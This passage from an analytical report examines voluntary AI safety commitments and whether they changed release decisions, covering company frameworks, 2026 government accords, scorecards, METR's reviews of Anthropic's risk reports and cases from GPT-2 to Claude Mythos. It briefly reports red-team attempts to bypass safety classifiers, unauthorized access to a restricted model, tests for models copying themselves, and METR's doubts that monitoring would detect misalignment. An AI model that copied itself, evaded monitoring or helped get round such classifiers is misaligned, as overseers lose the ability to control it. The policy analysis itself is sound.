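Later versions haven't restored the promise to pause. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic stated that it remains free to pause development "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate", a freedom every company has. The pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported shows that Anthropic is willing to hold models back, but a rival deciding whether to wait needs to know in advance that Anthropic will do so. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and the rules for updating risk assessments between reports. Anthropic has also expanded the channels through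 which staff can report possible breaches of the policy. These channels matter more than they would under a law, because employees are among the few people who could notice a breach.

### What a rival's release allows

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

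There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If anyone can already use a rival's model to plan an attack, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing the same help. If strict safeguards drive customers to the less careful rival, they may even do some damage. The argument is weaker if the rival might still fix the problem, or if its model is expensive or hard to use, since a new ability in ChatGPT would then reach many more people.

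The least careful company could end up setting the standard. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 10, and OpenAI normally requires 9. If a rival released an equally dangerous model with a score of 4, OpenAI could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the rival. Any other company with the same clause could do the same. The requirement about overall risk is meant to prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that requirement, which becomes easier to meet once a dangerous model is widely available.

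Google DeepMind's allowance for what rivals have already released can have the same effect.

OpenAI keeps its strict requirements unless a rival releases something dangerous first, while Anthropic promises to delay only when it is ahead. If two developers are level and neither has yet released a model with a certain dangerous ability, OpenAI's clause does not let it relax its requirements, but under Anthropic's appendix neither company would have to delay. This gap is important because, in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a close rival cuts its precautions.

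In principle, OpenAI's clause could also discourage a rival from rushing. It resembles the strategy in the repeated version of the two-company example, in which each company waits until the other rushes. A rival that knew OpenAI would respond by rushing too would gain less by going first. But this works only if the rival has something to lose when OpenAI lowers its safeguards, and a company that already releases with weak protections may not.

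### The arrangements of 2026

The US government returned to voluntary arrangements in 2026. Under the executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, developers can choose to give officials access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any power to license models, so officials who found a serious danger could only ask the developer to wait.

Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, called the order a step in the right direction. But he said the government also needed the power "to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable national security risk" (CGTN, 2026).

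Outsiders can't easily judge what the government tests for. In August the White House went through its framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules", according to Fortune (2026). It was unclear whether the White House withheld the framework for national security reasons or to avoid outside comment. There are good reasons to keep test questions about weapons secret, but it is harder to see why the public shouldn't know which models the government tests and what counts as a failure.

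The arrangement may be less voluntary than it looks. Fortune also reported that in June the government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on stronger security before they became available again. A developer deciding whether to share its next model knows that officials have other powers, but without a published standard it has little way to predict when they will use them.

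The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The name refers to AI in general, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain. The agreement also goes by the name Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It has four layers:

1. Technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) and keep it from breaking into computer systems.
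2. An internal team with enough authority to oversee those controls.
3. Assessment by independent outsiders.
4. An independent committee of the board, which reviews reports on the company's progress.

The first layer responds fairly directly to the Hugging Face breach. The agreement also improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, by giving people outside management a regular role in checking. But Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His list of agencies that could deal with misuse included the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can act on broken promises.

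The September text had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

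These dates make it easier to see whether a company has done anything, but they don't connect the checks to a release. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release a new model in January and receive the audit in the summer without breaking its promise. The company also writes the minimum standards itself.

The agreement relates to law differently from the promises of 2023, which were meant to last until regulation arrived. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, but Trump opposes such legislation and Congress is deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress and a lack of consensus had made an earlier congressional task force's proposals obsolete. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the agreement "a start", and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants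 Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* noted that it left room for a later law, though nobody has promised one.

The newest and vaguest promises are the ten Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026 by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions on international affairs. They grew out of a September meeting between King Charles and AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland. Constantin (2026) reports in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that Ditchley then developed the text in confidential talks with participants.

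*Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), a report in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, lists the principles. The one closest to a release decision is "Prudence at the frontier is common sense". Others are that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design" and that humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest. A company could claim to be prudent whether it delayed a model for six months or released it tomorrow.

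It isn't clear that any company has signed the Dumfries House Principles on AI. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse cites the BBC for a list of signatories that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) instead describes people from most of these companies as participants who contributed to the principles. It also quotes George Osborne of OpenAI, who welcomed the principles and said that developers have a responsibility to ensure that "safety sets the pace of progress".

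The Ditchley Foundation wanted to describe values and limits against which people could judge their choices, not to design a regulatory system. Critics may find that description useful when a company makes a careless release. Stuart Russell, president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, wanted more. According to The New Statesman, he told reporters that companies can't go on acting as if they get to decide what happens, and that governments should listen to the developers' own warnings.

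### The promises side by side

The last column below shows when a company could release a model without breaking its promise, even though someone had found a serious risk or had not finished checking for one.

| Promise | Duty before release | Who judges | When the company may go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Red-team major new models; report on significant releases | The company, with outside experts helping to test | After testing, whatever the result |
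| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Assess the model against published thresholds and keep risks below them | The company | If it judges its safeguards adequate, or has revised its thresholds |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since version 3.0 | Pursue its own list of safeguards and assess risks in regular reports | Anthropic, with outside reviewers in some cases | If it discloses the gaps, unless it leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |
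| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Add sufficient safeguards to a model with High capability | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its safety group and overseen by a board committee | With weaker safeguards, if a rival has released a comparable system with less protection |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Assess critical capabilities; make a safety case where needed | An internal governance body | If it finds the remaining risk acceptable, taking rivals' models into account |
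| Executive order, June 2026 | None; a developer may offer up to 30 days of access | Officials test, but the developer decides | Always, as far as the order is concerned |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | None tied to a release; set up controls, a team, an audit and board review | The company, its chosen auditor and a board committee | Before the auditor has finished |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | None beyond "prudence" | Nobody in particular | Whenever it considers the release prudent |

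## Have companies done what they promised?

As far as outsiders can tell, companies have kept their promises very unevenly. Most of the evidence comes from documents the companies chose to publish, so it shows what they have disclosed more reliably than what they have done.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The most complete study covers the 2023 White House commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and searched the companies' public documents up to the end of 2024. They scored companies only on these documents, not on leaks or press reports, so a company could raise its score simply by publishing more.

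One indicator, for example, requires a company to "empower" its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with misuse. To get the point, the company must identify such a team and document that the team has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. OpenAI and Anthropic both scored zero because the researchers found no public document that met the conditions, though the companies may still have such staff.

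Two of the four researchers independently scored every company and agreed in 363 of 480 cases, or about 76%. All four then discussed the remaining cases until they agreed. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, since it is hard to say what counts as "protecting children" or "advancing privacy".

The average score was 52% in the final version of the paper by Wang and colleagues and 53% in another version. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%. No company satisfied all 30 indicators.

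The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because the commitments were closer to what it was already doing. But Inflection signed in July and scored only 37%. The other six July signatories averaged 74%, and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety frameworks. Being a large developer with staff to write safety documents probably matters more than signing early.

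The overall averages hide a pattern that matters more for release decisions. These are some of the indicators on testing and reporting:

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report what people should not use it for | 15 |
| Have outside experts attack the model to find weaknesses | 8 |
| Have its own staff do so | 7 |
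| Publish its safety evaluations | 5 |
| Cover all the listed dangers when testing | 2 |

Every company described its model's abilities, which it would have done anyway to attract customers. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published safety evaluations that satisfied the researchers.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (One set of results gives 23% because it credits Palantir with full marks, although the same paper lists Palantir among the eleven.) Companies have a good reason to say little about this, since detailing their security could help a thief. But at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose something without much danger.

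A score of zero in this study does not prove that a company broke its promise. The companies promised to protect their weights but not to tell the public how, so a company that scored zero may still protect them very well. A zero on safety evaluations is stronger evidence, because the companies did promise to publish information about those. But some of the eleven companies that scored zero there may not have released a model powerful enough for the commitments to cover.

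The scores can also be too high. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, largely because companies that make no sound or images passed automatically. An automatic pass was worth four points out of 30, or 13 percentage points, as much as Apple's entire score. The researchers also gave credit for a good practice even if the company did something else that undermined it. A point also doesn't show that the company acted because of its promise.

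Companies sometimes gave themselves more credit than Wang and colleagues did. Meta said that publishing material about its models met the promise to share information, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems.

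An earlier check shows that a company can keep a vague promise with weak measures. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the bug bounties of Google, Microsoft and Meta technically complied but excluded important problems, such as ways to get around a model's refusals. Independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. He also found that Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, one of the dangers listed in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

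### Newer scorecards

The White House study stops at the end of 2024. The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July 2026. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The evidence was mostly public and ran to 3 June, and five of the companies also answered a survey. Each expert could decide how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

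| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score, out of 4.3 | Safety frameworks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

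Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose, but small changes in these grades mean little. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI scored 2.28. The institute had also added two indicators, on military use and major safety incidents, and one new expert had joined the panel.

The experts graded each company against their own idea of good practice rather than that company's promises, so a company that made no promises could still get an F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns, so a different panel might have graded less harshly. The institute says it can't verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth.

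Still, at least one company didn't keep its promise. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments and so promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. According to the institute, it still had none in the summer of 2026. Mistral signed too, and the institute was still urging it to publish a full framework. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build in the controls they need. That doesn't explain why Mistral lacked a full framework, though it may be a good argument for a different kind.

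Among the companies at the top of the table, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. The experts called this moving the goalposts. A company that rewrites a promise before having to act on it can say it never broke its word, so any simple count of kept and broken promises overstates how well companies have kept them.

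Outsiders also have less to check. Researchers at Stanford and other institutions compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) put the average at 40 out of 100. The previous average was 58, according to FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026).

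Part of that fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) uses stricter versions of several indicators and adds four companies, including xAI and the image company Midjourney. Leaving out these two, which scored 14 each, would raise the average only to about 45, so they account for roughly a quarter of the fall. It isn't clear how much of the rest is due to the stricter indicators and how much to companies becoming more secretive.

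The White House commitments never covered most of what this index measures, such as training data. The index is relevant because when nobody can check a promise, keeping it depends entirely on the company's good faith. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concluded that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, rather than on industry-wide incentives.

### Safety reports that came late

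It is easier to check whether a company published its safety results on time, because anyone can compare two dates. Three releases in 2025 caused disputes:

| Model | Release | System card | The company's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Mid-April, about three weeks later | The March version was "experimental", and a card would follow when the model became generally available |
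| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No separate card | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August, six weeks later | A safety adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities |

Google's defence is the weakest of these. People outside the company could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, and Google's label for that release didn't make the model less dangerous. When the model card came out, critics complained that it gave few details. But Google published it before the model became generally available in June, as it had promised, and the White House commitments set no deadline for these reports.

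The wording of the July 2023 White House commitments supports OpenAI, since they cover only models that surpass the industry's best, and GPT-4.1 was not even OpenAI's most capable model. xAI never signed those commitments. It did sign the Seoul commitments, which call for openness about how a company applies its safety framework but don't require a report on the day of release. The adviser's answer about Grok 4 didn't resolve critics' main complaint, which was that xAI had not yet published the results.

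These companies let people use new models before publishing full safety results, or without a system card, but none of them clearly broke a written promise by doing so. The delay still matters, because if a card published six weeks after release shows that testing was weak, customers have already built the model into their work, and outside experts have lost the chance to object while the company could easily change its plans.

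By September 2026 most new frontier models came with some kind of safety documentation, according to Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*. They were writing just after OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released models within a week. But they say companies often test for different things, and even two companies that report the same test may have used different versions, tools or settings. This makes it hard for a reader to tell which model is safer.

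A company can also publish a document on time and leave out something important. Anthropic first used classifiers to block help with biological weapons in May 2025. It disclosed in August 2026 that it had not run them on its contractors' conversations with its models until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes this as the most serious item in Anthropic's latest Risk Report. Contractors are easier to trace than anonymous members of the public, so the danger may have been smaller than the number of chats suggests. Anthropic also deserves some credit for disclosing the gap. But for eleven months, anyone scoring the company on its public documents would probably have assumed the classifiers were running everywhere.

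### What an outside check adds

An evaluator with access to a company's private evidence can find problems that a public scorecard would miss. METR has done several reviews with this kind of access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside those companies.

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February. METR gave its verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the company's models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because its safeguards or training had made them safe.

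Low risk is less reassuring when it depends on a model's limited ability than when it depends on safeguards, which may still keep a more capable model safe. The protection from limited ability weakens with every improvement, and Anthropic's business is to improve its models.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Wang and colleagues could not have found this, because they scored companies on what they published.

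The review itself had serious limits. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called its review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept its conclusions. An evaluator that knows a company can block its review may still soften it in advance, though METR's criticisms make that less likely here.

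METR's reviews can also lead a company to correct its reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the February report and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of "very low" risk from models that automate AI research. METR then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team. It also gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*).

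The first results came on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic set that threshold to mark when it should take the danger more seriously, so a dispute over whether its models have crossed it is also about whether the policy is working.

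Readers can't settle the question for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had made cuts. More access lets METR make a better-informed judgement, but the public has to take more of that judgement on trust.

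*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the public shouldn't rely on METR as a check on Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff. He also argues that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic could take away whatever authority METR has.

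METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic in public is some evidence that it is independent and that the arrangement isn't only for show. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because METR can say that a risk report is inadequate but can't make Anthropic delay a model until the report improves. The timing makes this worse. The August report covered models up to 15 July, and METR's review of the misalignment section appeared 97 days later, when Anthropic had already released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

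## Have voluntary norms changed when and how models are released?

A company can keep all its promises and still release the same model on the same day as it would have without them. Good evidence that a voluntary norm made a difference shows that the company delayed the release, restricted access or added safeguards, that a norm it had already stated called for this step, and that the step cost it money or customers. There must also be no simpler explanation, such as a shortage of computing power or a wish for publicity, that fits the facts equally well.

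A norm can change a company's release decision even if the company gives up little or nothing by following it. But such restraint is weak evidence that the norm worked, because the company might have chosen it anyway. Ruling out other explanations is the hardest part of showing that a norm had an effect, since nobody can observe what the company would have done without it.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues a piece of text, on 14 February 2019. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam, so at first it published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November.

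OpenAI cited its 2018 charter, where it had said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published. The charter didn't specify which dangers or models would justify holding something back, so it supported the delay but didn't require it.

OpenAI studied the model with outside researchers between release stages. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers gave the largest version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next size down. Another team found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest version's text, but the company thought the detector was too unreliable to use alone. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and the small gain in credibility made it more willing to publish the largest version.

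The lack of misuse could mean that the delay worked or that the danger was never great. The delay also became less useful over time. In August, two Brown University students published their own copy of the full-sized model, made with about $50,000 worth of computing.

The staged release of GPT-2 clearly changed who had access and when, but OpenAI gave up little by delaying, because the model wasn't a product and no customers were waiting for it. The staged release also brought a small laboratory a lot of attention.

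### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion in 2022

OpenAI risked more with DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. It announced the model on 6 April 2022 and put prospective users on a waiting list. It also filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data and blocked some requests, including attempts to make images of public figures. In July it began inviting a million people from the list and charging for heavier use.

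Stability AI published the weights of its rival generator, Stable Diffusion, on 22 August. Anyone with a suitable computer could make images without OpenAI's permission and switch off the filter that came with the model. OpenAI ended its waiting list 37 days later, on 28 September.

The order of events suggests that competition shortened the restriction, but doesn't prove it. OpenAI had started to widen access before Stable Diffusion came out, and it credited the final step to safety systems it had improved by watching how people used the model. A waiting list also helps a company short of computing power, so safety may not have been the only reason for it.

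Some companies kept their models restricted even after a rival made its own widely available. Google described a similar image generator, Imagen, in May 2022 but kept it from general use that year. Google and Meta have also held back video generators over concerns about misinformation and deepfakes, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Releases Opus 4.7, Not as ‘Broadly Capable’ as Mythos AI*.

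OpenAI kept blocking certain requests after it dropped the waiting list. A company can usually keep such safeguards without losing most of its customers, but people it turns away altogether can go to a rival.

### Claude Opus 4 in 2025

Claude Opus 4 comes closest to passing the whole test. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required level 3 safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. By 2025 the policy also required these safeguards if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below that threshold.

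When Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it couldn't rule this out as it had for every earlier model. It therefore activated the safeguards, including its classifiers and stronger protection for the weights. On the same day, it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older level 2 standard. Anthropic faced the same competitors and publicity for both models, so the difference in treatment probably came from its safety assessments.

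The safeguards had a commercial cost. In research published earlier that year, Anthropic found that a version of its classifiers increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24% and made the model refuse slightly more requests. Even without the policy, fear of being blamed for an attack might have led the company to add some protection, but the policy better explains why it had these safeguards ready on the day of release.

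The norm added protection without stopping the release or, as far as is publicly known, delaying it. Anthropic also loosened the norm slightly by narrowing the level 3 security standard in the same month. But the classifiers have stayed in use, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its June models describes them as standard on all its recent frontier models. OpenAI similarly activated its own safeguards against biological misuse for ChatGPT agent in July 2025, also without definitive evidence that the model was dangerous enough to need them.

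### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

In March 2026, a misconfigured website exposed drafts about an unreleased Anthropic model, and the company told Fortune (2026) that it was "being deliberate about how we release it". In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, Anthropic announced the model as Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available.

Anthropic's reason was that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to eleven named partners, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could repair their systems before attackers had a model as capable.

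Access to the model widened over the following weeks, reaching several hundred organisations by June, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of members of a private online forum also gained access, without permission, on the day of the announcement and then used the model regularly.

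#### Did Anthropic's policy require the restriction?

Anthropic stated in a footnote to the model's system card that its decision to restrict access "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, the company assessed the catastrophic risks from known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models and automated research, and judged each risk low or very low. It covered hacking in a separate chapter, where it wrote that it had "elected to restrict access".

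Readers disagreed about what the footnote meant. A commenter on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* objected to the conclusion that the policy had failed to hold back a dangerous model. Anthropic might instead have found a specific threat that called for a limited release, the commenter thought, rather than a general danger from a model that was too powerful. Both sides have a point, because Anthropic didn't break its policy, but the policy had no rule for the danger that worried the company most.

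This is a good argument for leaving companies some discretion, because a fixed list of dangers will sometimes omit one that matters. But Anthropic was also free to reverse its choice. If it had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, no outsider could have pointed to a clause in the policy that forbade it.

The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it released a significantly more capable model. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos* argues that Anthropic published this too late, because partners had the model well before 7 April. Anthropic's announcement confirms that many partners had been using it for several weeks. The dispute is about whether giving a model to selected partners counts as a public deployment.

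Norms may have had an indirect effect. In 2023 Anthropic promised the White House that it would test whether its models could help with cyberattacks, and tests of this kind showed what Mythos Preview could do. But a company that sells coding tools would probably have run many of these tests anyway.

Anthropic was also cautious about using the model internally. Early signs of the model's ability worried the company, so for the first time it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely, to check whether the model might damage the company's systems. Staff got access on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement.

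#### Computing power, publicity and other motives

The main rival explanation is that Anthropic lacked the capacity to serve everyone. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), Anthropic's leaked drafts described the model as "very expensive for us to serve" and said the company was working to make it much more efficient before any general release. The Economist's *Release tension* (2026) reported that Anthropic was already limiting how much customers could use Claude and had priced Mythos Preview at five times its best public model. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported that suspicions about capacity had grown, although Anthropic maintained that its motive was purely safety.

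Later events support part of this explanation. In June, Anthropic released a public model of the same class for $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than the $25 and $125 it charged for Mythos Preview. Even then, Anthropic included the new model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks because it expected very high demand.

Concern about hacking explains who got the model in April better than a shortage of computing power does, although Anthropic probably couldn't have offered it cheaply to everyone then. Anthropic could have rationed the model through high prices and usage limits, as it did in June. In April it instead offered up to $100 million in free usage, enough at its list price for about 800 billion tokens of output, and favoured organisations that maintain critical software. The leaked drafts already described a slow release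 focused on security, so Anthropic didn't invent the safety argument after people began to ask about capacity.

Publicity is harder to separate from safety, because a company that warns of a danger also advertises its product's power. The Economist described the board of an Asian lender calling in its chief executive to explain how the bank could get access. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, sees a pattern of "scare, hype, release" going back seven years, a period that includes GPT-2. The later public release doesn't show whether the motive was publicity or safety, because either would lead to a release. Anthropic had said from the start that it hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards.

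The flaws in other companies' software were real, and Anthropic said the software's maintainers had fixed the ones it described in detail, so the warning is unlikely to have been only marketing. It could still have been exaggerated. Lee noted that outside analysis had suggested the model's advance might be less alarming than Anthropic claimed.

The Economist gave two other commercial reasons for restricting a model. Restricting it keeps rivals from training their own systems on its answers, a practice called distillation. Software companies that let customers switch between developers' models also can't build on the restricted one, which may push those customers towards the developer's own tools.

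Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the restriction had hurt the company commercially, according to a summary of his Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). The summary gives no figure, and Amodei had an interest in saying so. Some loss is plausible, because Anthropic was keeping its best model from most of its customers, but it kept selling its Opus models and released two new ones in the meantime. Amodei also said Anthropic was "very far ahead" on model quality, and a company in that position can wait with less risk of being overtaken, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. The case therefore doesn't show how Anthropic would behave if a rival were level with it.

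#### What OpenAI did with its models

OpenAI also limited access, but only to versions of its models adapted for security work. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, it offered vetted users a security version of GPT-5.4. The ordinary model had been on sale since March. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published on 7 May, announced a limited preview of the security version of GPT-5.5, two weeks after OpenAI had released the ordinary model.

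OpenAI wasn't necessarily less careful, because its public model may have been less dangerous. Anthropic later reported results from a test that measures how far a model gets towards exploiting a known flaw. Mythos Preview reached 69% of the possible steps, GPT-5.5 reached 34%, and Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sold to the public, reached 40%. One test reported by a competitor isn't conclusive, but it suggests that OpenAI may not have had a comparable model to withhold. If so, OpenAI's behaviour shows that restricted access for security work was becoming common practice, but not that it would have held back a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

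#### The public release on 9 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from treating all existing safeguards as insufficient to launching publicly. Fable 5 was a new model, so Anthropic kept to its statement that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. But the model underlying Fable 5 was slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave vetted partners the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

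In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that its safeguards were now strong enough for a general release. New classifiers pass requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers seeking a reward found no general way around the classifiers in over 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

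The safeguards went beyond what Anthropic's own documents required. The company placed the model in the lower of two tiers for hacking risk in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses for regulatory purposes, and said it had "chosen" to add protection because the model did so well on its tests. It also restricted use of the model for biological research, despite judging that the model fell short of its threshold for new weapons. That judgement was much less clear than it had been for earlier models.

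These classifiers sometimes caught customers' harmless requests. Anthropic accepted this partly to save time, writing that it had favoured broad coverage "in order to launch Fable more quickly". Some of the safeguards also served Anthropic's commercial interests, because they blocked distillation and work on rival frontier models. Anthropic argued that this would avoid helping developers with weaker safeguards, but in one heading of the system card it called the restrictions on rival models "competitive use safeguards".

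Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* offers an economic explanation for why Anthropic released Fable 5 if Mythos was so dangerous. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that the launch came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares. The timing is consistent with both a commercial motive and Anthropic's account that the safeguards were ready. The company had good reason to finish the safeguards quickly, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have waited another six months if they had fallen short. Three days after the launch, a government order led Anthropic to suspend access to both models.

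### Which parts of a release do norms move?

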